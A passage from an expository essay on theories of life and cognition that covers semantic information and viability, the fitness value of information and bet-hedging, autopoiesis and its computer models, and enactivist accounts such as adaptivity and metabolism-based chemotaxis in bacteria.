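In the main simulations R was four times r, so a forager could misjudge the direction of food by up to 14.5° and still collect every piece it aimed at. That precision corresponds to about 3.6 bits per detection. A more precise sensor only shortens the route. By the team's formula, a forager at this threshold lives as if its food were at most about 4% farther away than it really is.

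The formula does not include speed or fuel consumption. The threshold did not change when the team varied the forager's speed, used the median lifetime instead of the average, or had the forager wander at random between detections. The lifetime gained per additional bit was greatest near the threshold. Even a forager with a useless sensor sometimes runs into food. For the main simulations, the formula gives such a forager an average lifetime of 0.83 full tanks, compared with 0.5 if it found nothing.

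The threshold assumes that the forager never corrects its heading. A forager that checked again on the way could use a much cruder sensor, just as *E. coli* climbs a gradient with very little information about each run. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, applied strictly, would require infinitely many bits rather than 3.6, because any sensor noise lengthens some routes and slightly reduces viability. The 3.6-bit threshold marks where the forager starts to miss food. This is a more useful quantity, but using it means ignoring small losses in viability.

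### What a cue is worth to a lineage

Natural selection depends on how fast a lineage multiplies, and the link between bits of information and this growth rate can be exact. Suppose each generation is equally likely to face wet or dry weather, and each organism develops as either a wet type or a dry type. An organism that matches the weather leaves four offspring, and one that does not match leaves none. If all members of a lineage develop as the same type, the lineage dies out the first time the weather is wrong for them. If half develop as each type, half leave four offspring each, so the population doubles every generation. This strategy is called bet-hedging.

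Now suppose that all the organisms receive the same forecast before they develop, and that it is right 90% of the time. If they all trusted it, the lineage would die out at the first mistake. The best strategy is for 90% of them to follow the forecast and 10% to do the opposite. The population then multiplies by 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 when the forecast is right and by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 when it is wrong. Because growth compounds, the long-term rate is the average of the logarithms:

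0.9 log₂ 3.6 + 0.1 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 1.53 doublings per generation.

Without the forecast, the growth rate is 1 doubling. The forecast raises it by 0.53, which equals the mutual information between the forecast and the weather. A sensor that is right 90% of the time also provides 0.53 bits.

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, discovered this relation in the 1950s while studying gambling. According to *Information theory and adaptation* (2010), the logarithmic growth rate of a gambler's capital cannot exceed the mutual information between the outcome of the game and the betting strategy. *The fitness value of information* proves the corresponding biological result, that a cue increases growth rate by at most the mutual information between the cue and the environment. The increase equals this maximum if hedging is worthwhile and the cue is weak enough. Calculating the maximum doesn't require knowing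 what the cue means.

The gain can be smaller if mistakes do less harm. Suppose a mismatched organism leaves one offspring instead of none. Without a forecast, a lineage that hedges equally multiplies by 2.5 per generation, or 1.32 doublings. With the 90% forecast, the lineage does best if all its members follow it, which gives 1.8 doublings. The gain is 0.48, slightly less than the 0.53 bits of mutual information the forecast provides. If the forecast is right less than 80% of the time, some hedging is best again and the gain equals the mutual information exactly.

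The gain can also exceed the information that each organism has. In the original example, suppose that each organism observes the weather and is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then 90% of a large population matches the weather in every generation, and the growth rate is log₂ 3.6, or 1.85 doublings. The gain is 0.85, although each observation carries only 0.53 bits. The limit still holds because all the observations together would identify the weather almost with certainty, which is worth up to 1 bit. A related general result in *When unreliable cues are good enough* (2013) is that if cues vary within a generation, each cue is less reliable but its fitness value does not fall.

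In a bacterial population, a few cells stop dividing, which slows growth in good conditions but lets those cells survive antibiotics. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, list other examples of this bet-hedging, including drug-resistant cancer cells and the ways microbes switch between sugars. They modelled a population with two phenotypes in an environment that switches at random between two states. With the overall frequencies of phenotypes and environments held fixed, more mutual information between the two always meant faster growth, though each further increase added less.

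In their model, a population can also have mutual information with its environment without any of its cells sensing it. Even if cells switch phenotypes at random, the type that suits the current environment multiplies faster, so the mix of types comes to reflect the environment.

### Organisms, hurricanes and simple chemistry

Bartlett and colleagues treat the fitness value of information as a special kind of semantic information and argue that organisms, unlike hurricanes, use such information to stay viable. The enactive tradition has a related idea, adaptivity, which does not rely on information theory. Bartlett and colleagues compare scrambling to a gene knockout, which disables a gene to see whether the organism suffers. Scrambling instead removes a correlation, and the experimenter does not need to know which molecules carry it.

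The contrast with hurricanes depends on how the analyst sets up the test. Kolchinsky and Wolpert moved hurricanes only between stretches of warm ocean. If they had also included land and cold water, scrambling would have stranded some hurricanes on land, where they would have weakened, and the correlation between hurricanes and warm water would have had a high value. Bartlett and colleagues could reasonably reply that a hurricane does not gather this information and merely forms where the water is warm. But that reply requires the second version of the test, which leaves the starting positions alone and scrambles only the information that arrives later.

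They suggest several experiments on chemical systems much simpler than a cell:

- **Replicators in a flow reactor.** Molecules that make copies of themselves grow in a vessel that is exposed to changing light. Weak green light favours some of them and strong orange light favours others. The mixture left over from one period retains a trace of the previous light. If the light in one period helps to predict the light in the next, this trace is a useful cue. When the mixture forgets at an intermediate speed, production should rise in proportion to the mutual information between successive periods.
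- **A chemical garden.** Electrodes apply a varying voltage to a growing mineral structure, and the experimenter gradually makes the pattern of variation more complex. The question is whether activity inside the garden becomes more complex as well.
- **Scrambled RNA.** In a mixture of RNA strands and short protein chains, the experimenter randomises one stretch of sequence at a time and measures how much worse the strands replicate. The result would show which parts of the sequence matter, much like a measurement of functional information.

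The flow reactor is the most informative of these because theory predicts how much production should increase, and an experiment could contradict that prediction. The chemical garden is the least informative because it could follow a complicated voltage without lasting any longer as a result, just as a loudspeaker follows music. Bartlett and colleagues recognise that feedback has to connect information processing to viability, but the measurements they describe would detect only whether the garden follows the voltage.

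So far, most of the evidence comes from computer models. Bartlett and colleagues report that thresholds like the forager's also appeared in Daisyworld, a model planet whose plants regulate its temperature, and in networks of coupled oscillators. Oscillators are not alive in any ordinary sense, so a threshold alone is not a sign of life. It shows that some correlations affect viability as the modeller defined it.

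### Low entropy and being alive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose entropy partly because physics relates it to heat and work, and partly because a living system has to keep it low. They cite an estimate that, for every arrangement of an *E. coli* cell's atoms that makes a living bacterium, about 2^46,000,000 do not. Suppose that a system has |X| possible states, of which only |A| are living ones. Then

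p(alive) ≲ (log|X| − S) / (log|X| − log|A|).

As the entropy S approaches its maximum, log|X|, the probability of being alive has to approach zero.

Low entropy does not guarantee life, however, as they acknowledge, because a system may stay reliably within a narrow range of states in which it is dead. A thousand mice frozen in identical positions are nearly alike and stay that way for years, while a thousand living mice differ in posture, heart rate and stomach contents and change from second to second. The frozen mice may well have the lower entropy, in which case their viability, as the formula defines it, would be higher. Information that led a mouse into the freezer would then have a positive value.

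Other measures of viability avoid this problem but have drawbacks. One is the probability that the system is in a living state, but nobody can list the living states of even a bacterium. Another is the distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, but a system in contact with both a hot and a cold body generally has no equilibrium state to measure from. Sowinski and colleagues can use lifetime because they defined a forager without fuel as dead. Biologists can usually tell whether a cell is dead, so lifetime is probably the best choice for experiments. But it cannot help explain the difference between living and dead, because measuring it requires already knowing that difference.

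The choice of measure also brings back the problem that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. They admit that the scientist, not the system, selects the viability function. They defend using viability by arguing that every physical system has a viability function, while not every system has a utility function, and that a system must continue to exist to achieve almost any other goal. Some later work has broadened the idea. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) describes semantic information as what a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence", but a drug delivery system's designer sets its goal.

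### Whose survival, and for how long

The value of information also depends on the time span. A bird's memory of where it hid food is useless over the next minute but may keep it alive over a winter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that for a human the span should be somewhere between a tenth of a second, the fastest reaction time, and a hundred years. Whether something is useful always depends on how far ahead one looks, so an amount of valuable information in bits is meaningless without a time span.

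The boundary between system and environment is harder to settle. LuValle and colleagues treat it as part of the observer's description and propose checking whether results hold across several plausible boundaries. Bartlett and colleagues warn that different ways of grouping a system's states can also give substantially different results. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the boundary, time span and starting distribution that give the most semantic information. A system would then be an agent to the degree that it has such information. They leave open which of their measures to maximise. Maximising ΔV would favour systems for which a single bit prevents disaster, while maximising I_sem would favour those that need many distinctions to survive.

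Some animals use information in ways that kill them. When a honeybee detects a mammal attacking its nest, it stings the intruder and usually dies, because the sting tears out of its body. A bee that failed to notice the attack would live longer. If we treat the single bee as the system, its information has negative value, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret as a mistake, as with the agent that runs away from food. But the bee has correctly identified an attacker, and its sting helps protect the colony's young. Parents that risk their lives for their offspring raise the same problem.

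The usual solution is to choose a larger system, such as the colony or the lineage. Bartlett and colleagues allow this because they count a cell, a population or an entire biosphere as an agent, as long as its persistence is measurable. Explaining bet-hedging requires the same choice. In the 90% forecast example, the organisms that develop against the forecast die in nine generations out of ten, yet the lineage would not survive without them. On this approach, the information matters to the lineage, and an organism may use it to its own detriment.

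Growth rate cannot replace survival altogether, because some living things do not reproduce. A thirsty mule that smells water and walks towards it uses information it needs to stay alive, but a measure based on its offspring would give that information no value.

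## Autopoiesis: life as self-production

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of viability can give a frozen mouse a higher score than a living one, because the score depends on how predictable a system's state is and not on what maintains the system. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela started from what maintains it. In the 1960s Maturana taught biology to medical students in Santiago, who kept asking what had stayed the same in living things since life began. He could list growth, heredity, reproduction and other characteristics, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living thing is. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer calls such a list the characteristics answer. The usual alternative, the components answer, lists the molecules and reactions found in living things.

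*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) includes an essay, first published in Chile in 1972, that defines life by how its processes connect rather than by a list.

### A network that makes its own parts

An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. The components interact in ways that keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they make it a distinct unit in space.

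A bacterium such as *E. coli* fits this definition well. Its ribosomes build enzymes, and some of these enzymes make the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the ribosomes, enzymes and raw materials from drifting apart, and proteins embedded in it let sugar in. Other enzymes break down the sugar, which supplies energy and material for new ribosomes, enzymes and membrane.

A car also consists of connected processes, but a factory makes its parts. Maturana and Varela call such a machine allopoietic, meaning that it produces something other than itself. A set of molecules that speed up one another's production in a flask comes closer to autopoiesis, but the reactions did not make the flask. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, therefore suggests "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation" as a rough description of autopoiesis, in which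 the network has to make whatever holds it together.

Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the set of relations that make it a system of a certain kind, and the structure is the actual components and the relations between them. When *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose, its structure changes but its organisation does not. The bacterium dies if it loses its organisation. The same organisation could exist in other materials, so life elsewhere might use quite different molecules.

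This sounds like Putnam's view that pain depends on functional organisation, not chemistry, but Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, predicted that all functionalist approaches to life would fail because they do not identify the mechanism by which a living thing makes itself a unit. von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, objects that Maturana and Varela never state exactly which relations make up the autopoietic organisation. So it is unclear whether all single-celled organisms share one organisation or have several that all count as autopoietic.

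The circular part of the definition is organisational closure, in which every process in a network depends on other processes in the network and enables others. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, point out that people often confuse closure with feedback. A thermostat and a heater affect each other through feedback, but neither builds the other, whereas a cell's enzymes and membrane exist only because of each other. Rubin and colleagues interpret closure as a circle of causes that produce one another, which is close to Robert Rosen's closure to efficient causation.

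A cell is closed in this sense even though it takes in food and gives off heat and waste. Closure also does not always involve production. Maturana and Varela regard the nervous system as closed because activity in neurons leads to more activity in neurons, although this activity does not make the neurons.

The definition easily excludes the frozen mouse, because relations of production exist only while production continues, and the mouse's processes have stopped. But laboratories keep *E. coli* at −80 °C for years and revive it by warming it. On a strict reading, the bacteria die in the freezer and come back to life, which few biologists would say. One could reply that production has only slowed down, but then the definition needs a minimum rate. Maturana and Varela make this harder by insisting that a system is either autopoietic or not, from which they conclude that the first autopoietic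 systems cannot have arisen gradually through intermediate forms.

### The computer model of 1974

Varela (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, a paper with Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, presented a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system. Particles of three kinds move at random on a two-dimensional grid: substrate (S), catalyst (C) and links (L). Three reactions can occur:

- Production: C + 2S → C + L. Next to a catalyst, two substrate particles combine into a link, and the catalyst remains unchanged.
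- Bonding: L + L → L–L. A link can bond to at most two others, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
- Decay: L → 2S. Any link may break down into substrate at any time.

Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but catalysts and free links cannot.

Suppose a ring closes around a catalyst. Substrate enters, and the catalyst turns it into links that cannot leave. Eventually a link in the ring decays and leaves a gap. Because free links are now plentiful inside, one is likely to drift into the gap and bond to the loose ends before the catalyst escapes. The reactions thus produce the ring that keeps their ingredients together. According to Varela, this repair works only within certain ranges of decay and movement.

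In the 1990s Barry McMullin set out to rebuild the model and found significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the published results (McMullin 1997). The new version, called SCL after the three kinds of particle, therefore kept the general chemistry but not the algorithm.

McMullin and Varela report in *Rediscovering computational autopoiesis* that, besides the three reactions, the model needs a rule that the 1974 paper did not mention. They found it only by examining unpublished source code for an early version of the model. According to von Kamp, whose thesis McMullin supervised, the rule stops two links from bonding if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. Without it, free links inside the ring tend to bond to one another. Bonded links cannot move, so they cannot reach a gap and repair it.

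A ring that repairs itself still appears once the rule is included, so the discovery does not refute the theory. But it shows that the minimal chemistry was more complicated than readers of the 1974 paper had reason to believe.

von Kamp raises a more serious problem. No reaction in the original model makes a catalyst, so the simulated cell cannot replace the one component on which all production depends. The 1974 paper included a six-point key for recognising autopoietic systems, and its last point requires the system to produce its remaining components. However, the key makes an exception for outside elements that production permanently needs, and this exception covers the catalyst. von Kamp argues that the exception contradicts the circularity at the centre of the definition, and concludes that the original cells are not autopoietic. This seems right, although it is a fault in the model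 and not in the idea. von Kamp's extended version adds autocatalysis and flexible membranes. Its cells grow and divide, and von Kamp does count them as autopoietic.

If autopoiesis is all or nothing and requires a closed boundary, a cell ceases to exist when a gap opens in its ring, and repairing the gap creates a new cell. It would be more natural to say that the same cell survived some damage, but then the definition has to allow brief interruptions.

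Maturana and Varela would not call even a perfect simulation of a cell alive, because they equate life with autopoiesis in physical space and the simulated particles exist only in a computer's description.

### Triggers and instructions

Maturana and Varela hold that an outside event can trigger a change in a living system, but the system's structure at the time determines what the change will be. Lactose leads a normal *E. coli* cell to make the enzymes that digest it, but has no such effect on a mutant that lacks the genes for them. For this reason, Maturana and Varela say that autopoietic systems have no inputs or outputs. Events perturb these systems, which either compensate or disintegrate.

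When two systems, or an organism and its surroundings, repeatedly perturb each other, they may gradually change in ways that make them fit together, as a shoe and a foot do. Maturana and Varela call this history of mutual change structural coupling. An observer who sees only the result may think that one side instructed the other.

Maturana came to this view partly through research on vision. In 1959 he and several colleagues had described cells in the frog's eye as detectors of things in the outside world, such as prey. In the 1960s he studied colour vision in pigeons and could not match the activity of retinal cells to the colours of objects, because many different mixtures of light produce the same colour experience. He and his co-workers had more success relating the activity to the colours an observer experiences. Maturana concluded that the nervous system is a closed network, that the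 outside world only triggers its activity, and that nothing in its operation distinguishes perception from hallucination.

The evidence shows only that colour vision does not copy the light coming from each point. Activity that depends on comparisons across a scene can still carry a great deal of Shannon information about that scene.

Maturana and Varela's later book for general readers, *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), explains the idea with a story about a man who has spent his whole life in a submarine. People on the shore see it surface and congratulate him by radio on avoiding the reefs. He replies that he knows nothing about reefs and has only moved levers and knobs to maintain certain relations between his instruments. The people on the shore can talk about reefs because they see both the submarine and the rocks, just as biologists can speak of signals, codes and representations because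 they see both the organism and its surroundings.

Maturana and Varela accept that DNA takes part in determining which proteins a cell makes, a relation they call specificity. In their view, the word "code" adds only a comparison with things that people design.

Part of this argument agrees with information theory, in which researchers also choose what counts as input and output. Experimenters measure the rate at which *E. coli* gathers information by recording both the cell and its surroundings, so the rate describes a relation between the two. But a relation can be real even if only an outsider can see it. Only someone on the shore can see the distance between the submarine and the reef, but the submarine would still be damaged if that distance fell to zero.

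The genetic code, in the narrow sense that Godfrey-Smith defended, does not depend on an observer, because a cell's own adaptor molecules match triplets to amino acids. Maturana and Varela could reply that this matching is a fact about chemistry, and then the dispute is mostly about the word "code". Their argument has more force against the idea that DNA contains a program for a whole organism, because producing an organism depends on the entire network of processes.

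The ring in the 1974 model repairs itself without containing any description of a ring, so it is a counterexample to the view of Farnsworth and colleagues that autopoiesis means following a program. The computer running the model does follow a program, but that program represents the laws of chemistry, not instructions inside the cell. If the cell's own structure counts as the program, following it means only that the parts behave as their structure determines, which Maturana and Varela already accept.

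### Why living counts as cognition

Maturana and Varela take knowing to be effective action, meaning conduct that lets an organism go on living in its surroundings, rather than the nervous system's representation of an outside world. On this account, organisms without a nervous system can also know. Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, had already concluded that "living as a process is a process of cognition".

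The 1972 essay defines a system's cognitive domain as all the interactions the system can undergo without losing its identity. The domain depends on the system's structure, so organisms with different structures know different things, and what an organism knows changes as its structure changes.

The essay also describes living systems as purposeless, because purposes belong to the observer's description. Twenty-five years later, Varela distinguished an organism's environment, which a physicist could describe without mentioning the organism, from its world, which consists of what matters to it. In the environment, sucrose is a molecule that diffuses and crosses membranes. It is food only in the world of a bacterium whose metabolism uses it to keep the bacterium going. A rock in the same sucrose gradient has no such world. Varela insisted that this does not bring back purposes, since the bacterium's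 world follows from its self-production. It is still a considerable change, because sucrose now has value for the bacterium even if nobody is observing.

### The cognitive domain of a glider

Nobody can list all the interactions that make up a real cell's cognitive domain. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer chose a system small enough to make this possible. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell stays live only if it has two or three live neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

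Beer treats the 17 dead cells that touch the glider's five live ones as its boundary, so the whole glider occupies 22 cells. The live cells have no neighbours outside this group, so the surroundings can affect them only by first changing a boundary cell. The arrangement of live cells at one step determines both the live cells and the boundary at the next. In a companion paper, *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), Beer argues that such patterns are networks of interdependent processes that construct themselves and maintain their own boundaries.

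Another 24 cells border the glider's boundary, and they are the only surroundings that can affect it at the next step. Each can be live or dead, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations. Beer divided the possible perturbations into those that destroy the glider and those it survives, and mapped its responses to the second group. The interactions it survives make up its cognitive domain.

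A few cases show what this involves. Take the glider marked # on the left below, which is moving down and to the right. If its surroundings contain a single live cell, then in 13 of the 24 positions that cell dies without affecting the glider. In the other 11, the next pattern is not a glider. But the glider survives if four live cells, marked +, are in these places:

```
now               one step later
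+ . # . . +       . . . . . .
. . . # . .       . . . # . .
. # # # . +       . . # # . .
. . . . . +       . . # . # .
```

One step later the added cells are gone, and a complete glider remains, moving back the way it came. If only the top-left cell is present, the glider turns into a motionless pattern of six cells, called a beehive, within three steps.

This is exactly what Maturana and Varela mean by a trigger. The same cell destroys the glider when no other cell is present and helps to turn it around when three others are, and in both cases the outcome follows from the glider's own arrangement. The glider also responds in the same way to empty surroundings and to any of the 13 harmless cells, so it cannot know the differences between them.

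The example also shows how little cognition in this sense requires. The glider turns round because four cells happen to be in certain places, not because there is danger ahead, and its response does not tend to protect it. The glider may also not be autopoietic. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis requires self-production and intrinsic instability. The glider's cells do die unless the pattern renews them, but the renewal uses no material and takes no work.

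### Vesicles that produce themselves

Chemists have built simple systems that come closer to a physical case of autopoiesis. Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zurich first used reverse micelles, tiny water droplets in an oily liquid, each surrounded by a layer of soap-like molecules. Varela describes how a reaction inside the droplet makes more of the molecules that form its boundary.

In 2001 Helmut Zepik, Luisi and a colleague reported a version with both production and decay. They used vesicles, hollow spheres enclosed by a double layer of oleic acid, a common fatty acid. The vesicles take up oleic anhydride, which reacts with water in the layer to form more oleic acid. At the same time, an oxidising agent converts oleic acid into a substance that does not form membranes. If production is faster than destruction, the vesicles grow and multiply. If the two rates are equal, the vesicles persist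 while their molecules are replaced. If destruction is faster, the vesicles disappear.

These vesicles are arguably autopoietic, since the membrane promotes the reaction that makes it. If so, Maturana and Varela's theory implies that the vesicles are alive and cognitive. One can avoid this conclusion by denying that a single reaction amounts to a network, but then the theory needs a criterion for how many reactions are enough.

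Michel Bitbol, a philosopher of science, and Luisi took a different approach in *Autopoiesis with or without cognition* (2004). They kept Maturana and Varela's idea that cognition is an interaction in which an organism and its environment define each other, and divided it into two levels, using terms from the psychologist Jean Piaget. In assimilation, a cell takes in its usual nutrients and makes them part of itself. In accommodation, it changes its metabolism to deal with an unfamiliar molecule. A bacterium can do both. A vesicle only absorbs a precursor that the experimenter supplies, which in their view falls short of even the lowest level of cognition. They concluded that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient.

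Farnsworth and colleagues cite this result to support their claim that life needs cognition as well as autopoiesis, but they treat cognition as a kind of information processing. Bitbol and Luisi used the term to mean metabolic interaction, which they explicitly contrasted with the representational view. Their argument therefore supports separating autopoiesis from cognition, but not an informational account of either.

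Paul Bourgine and John Stewart reached a similar conclusion in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, also from 2004, which uses a mathematical model of a simple three-dimensional cell. They define a system as cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a specific way, so as to satisfy a condition for its viability. By this definition, a system can be autopoietic without being cognitive, as with a vesicle that only turns over its membrane. It can also be cognitive without being autopoietic, and one possible example is a factory-made robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Bourgine and Stewart propose that a system with both properties is alive.

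The disagreement depends on what the concept of cognition has to explain. If cognition includes every interaction that a self-producing system survives, then all living things are cognitive by definition, and so are the vesicles. Under Bourgine and Stewart's definition, observation could disprove the link between life and cognition, because one can check whether a system's responses help to keep it viable. Their definition also fits *E. coli* better, since chemotaxis does more than leave the cell intact. But it counts some machines as cognitive, and it requires specifying the condition a system must satisfy to stay viable.

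Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, argues that autopoietic theory focuses on internal closure at the expense of interaction with the environment. Even a candle flame maintains itself by keeping hot enough to burn, vaporising its own wax and drawing in fresh oxygen, but it has no other process to turn to when the wax runs out. A bacterium can also change how it maintains itself when conditions change, by switching between running and tumbling. This capacity is close to what enactive philosophers call adaptivity.

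## Enactivism: how self-maintenance becomes cognition

Enactivism is the view that cognition is an organism's activity in its world, not the processing of internal representations. Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They thought cognitive science left out people's own experience, and they drew on Buddhist meditation as well as biology to include it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, they defined cognition as bringing forth domains of significance through activity that depends on the organism's past interactions with its surroundings. They denied that a mind collects information about a ready-made world and builds a representation of it.

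Colour vision is one of Varela's examples. Most people have three kinds of cone cell and can match almost any light with a mixture of three others. Many birds have four kinds of cone, so the colours they see vary along four dimensions and aren't just human colours in finer detail. The light a leaf reflects doesn't determine how many dimensions of colour there are.

An information theorist could accept all of this and say that the bird's eye keeps part of a signal that the human eye discards. Enactivism is distinctive because it explains why any difference matters to an organism at all, and Varela returned to the single cell for that explanation.

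### From identity to concern

In 1997 Varela argued that an organism's processes keep producing a distinct unit, which he called its identity. He meant a continuing process, not a psychological self. This unit provides a point of reference, because events in the surroundings can help it continue or break it down. He therefore held that sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, cannot digest sucrose, but some wild strains can, so the same sucrose solution would be food only for those wild strains.

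Petrol fuels one engine and ruins another, but neither engine has anything at stake. Varela explained why an organism does by pointing to self-production. An engine lasts for years without running, whereas a bacterium exists only as long as its own activity replaces what it loses. Varela described this as a permanent lack. If a substance in the cell runs low or the membrane tears, the cell's processes respond to what is missing, for example by taking in more of a nutrient or moving elsewhere. Enactivists say that an organism is concerned with its own continuation, and they use the term "sense-making" for how it relates to its surroundings as good or bad for that continuation.

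Thompson (2007), in *Mind in Life*, extended this account to minds in general. He used Varela's idea of an autonomous system, a network of processes that depend on one another, make the system a unit and determine which interactions it can have. A cell makes itself a unit by producing its own membrane, but an insect colony can be autonomous with only a social and territorial boundary. In an animal with a nervous system, sensing and movement depend on each other. Thompson argues that this loop produces a sensorimotor self, much as metabolism produces a bodily self.

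For Thompson, what counts as information depends on the history, structure and needs of the system that uses it. He criticises cognitive scientists who treat information as something that internal states encode regardless of context, because an outside observer then has to decide what the states are about and what counts as an error. He also reports the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's argument that the computational theory of mind mistakes a social activity for an inner one. The original computer was a person calculating with pen and paper, which takes hands, eyes and a shared system of symbols. Cognitive scientists then placed the symbols inside the head and left out the rest. The theory may well have arisen this way, but a confused origin would not make it false.

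Thompson's concept of autonomy also involves an observer. One objection to it is that a nervous system cannot be closed, since its activity passes through muscles and the outside world before returning to the senses. Thompson replies that "system" and "autonomy" are guides for investigation, so whether something counts as autonomous depends on the context and the investigator's interests. This reply is sensible, but it weakens the contrast with information theory, whose results also depend on researchers' choices.

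### Why self-production is not enough

Varela's 1997 paper denied that the account implied any purposes, but five years later, in *Life after Kant*, he and Andreas Weber argued that it did. Immanuel Kant had argued that people cannot help seeing an organism as purposeful, because its parts produce one another, but cannot know that it really is. Weber and Varela answered that autopoiesis explains how purposes arise in nature, since a system that produces itself has its own continuation as a goal.

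Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, shared their aim but found a gap in their argument. A system either is autopoietic or is not, so the definition of autopoiesis cannot explain why some living states are better than others.

Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 20 units. It has 60 units and loses 2 a minute, so it has 20 minutes to live. It is producing itself after one minute and still doing so after 19, when it has 22 units left. By the standard of autopoiesis, nothing goes wrong until it dies. A cell that was only autopoietic might withstand a shock, but it could not be hungry or sick.

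Suppose the cell also has a mechanism that makes enzymes to digest a second kind of sugar, and that this mechanism switches on when the store is below 40 units and falling. The cell starts making the enzymes just after the tenth minute, and the store begins to recover. If the store is at 30 but rising because the cell has drifted into richer surroundings, the mechanism stays off.

Di Paolo calls this capacity adaptivity. Near the limits of its viability, an adaptive system can tell whether a change is moving it towards or away from breakdown, and it acts to slow or reverse a drift towards breakdown. Responding only to the level of the store would not be enough, because 30 and falling calls for a different response from 30 and rising. With adaptivity, the cell's own behaviour shows that some states are worse than others.

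A system can regulate something without depending on that regulation to exist. A thermostat corrects a falling temperature, but it would still exist if the room froze. Enactivists therefore also require precariousness, which means that each process in the network would run down or stop without the support of the others. A cell's enzymes break down and its membrane leaks, so it has to keep working to exist. Candle flames and self-producing vesicles are also precarious, but they are not adaptive.

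Adaptivity brings enactivism closer to the informational accounts than enactivists usually admit. A cell can respond differently to rising and falling stores only if something inside it correlates with the change, and that correlation is mutual information. An enactivist can accept this and still hold that the correlation matters only because the cell is precarious. Kolchinsky and Wolpert similarly tie semantic information to a system's continued existence, but they do not require the system to regulate anything.

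### A bacterium steered by its metabolism

In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported evidence from *E. coli* against the sugar example's suggestion that a bacterium swims towards sugar because sugar feeds it. Some chemicals that *E. coli* digests readily do not attract it, and some that it cannot digest do. Certain mutants still digest a substance but no longer swim towards it. *E. coli* also cannot digest MeAsp, the attractant that Mattingly and colleagues used to measure the information rate. Adler's results led biologists to attribute chemotaxis to receptors and a signalling pathway that operate independently of metabolism.

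Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, point to evidence that bacteria's movement towards chemicals sometimes depends on metabolism. The bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* does not swim towards indigestible imitations of nutrients. If a chemical blocks the digestion of one nutrient, the bacterium stops swimming towards that nutrient but not towards others. Even *E. coli* has to use oxygen chemically to swim towards it.

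The team then simulated a bacterium without receptors or a signalling pathway. It contains a catalyst that turns a material and an energy source into more of the catalyst, plus waste. The catalyst constantly breaks down, so the cell needs a steady supply of the material and the energy source. The cell swims in a straight line but may tumble at any step, with a probability proportional to the concentration of the catalyst. A well-fed cell therefore tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a hungry one wanders until it reaches a richer place. *E. coli* usually responds to attractants in the opposite way, by tumbling less.

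In each test, the team spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square and changed what the square contained.

| Surroundings | Result |
|---|---|
| A patch rich in both resources | The bacteria gathered in the patch |
| The same patch, with a second pair of nutrients everywhere | Far fewer gathered there, because the cells were already well fed |
| Two patches with different nutrients, then a chemical that blocks the use of one | The bacteria left the patch they could no longer use and stayed in the other |
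| Nutrients everywhere, then a toxin concentrated in one area | The bacteria moved away from the toxin |
| An energy source on the right, and the material needed to use it only in a strip on the left | Only bacteria that had passed through the strip gathered on the right |
| Two resources increasing in perpendicular directions, with a patch of toxin | The bacteria gathered where the combination kept their metabolism going |

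The toxin interferes with metabolism, so the catalyst declines, the cell tumbles less and it leaves, although no part of the cell detects the toxin. A cell like this can avoid a poison that none of its ancestors met. Egbert and colleagues imagine two substances that are poisonous separately but nutritious together. A cell steered by its metabolism would stay where both are present and leave where it finds only one, whereas a cell that relied on receptors would have to evolve special machinery to do so. They describe the cell as integrating information from several gradients, language that many enactivists avoid.

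Real bacteria may do something similar. Fumarate, a substance cells make as they break down food, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. *E. coli* can also perform a kind of chemotaxis without most of its usual signalling pathway. When the paper appeared, nobody had tested whether fumarate steers bacteria as in the model.

The model is a proof of concept. The team set its reaction constants by hand, and the simulated bacteria use no energy to swim and do not use up the food around them. It is even weaker support for the idea that cognition comes from self-production. The reactions do not make the cell's membrane, so the bacteria are not autopoietic. Egbert and colleagues also acknowledge that the catalyst does not need to make more of itself for the cells to move towards food. An ordinary reaction would produce much of the same behaviour, as long as its product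 increased tumbling.

The cell also responds to the level of its catalyst but not to whether that level is rising or falling, so it is not adaptive on a strict reading of Di Paolo's definition. When the team later added one reactant to the network, the cells climbed gradients.

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found situations in which simple metabolic steering fails to prolong survival, and others in which responding only to the surroundings fails. A metabolic response to a poison begins only after the poison has started to do harm, while a fixed receptor keeps attracting a cell to something it can no longer use. A simple switching mechanism was enough to combine the two strategies, and there is experimental evidence that *E. coli* has both.

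### Three claims about life and mind

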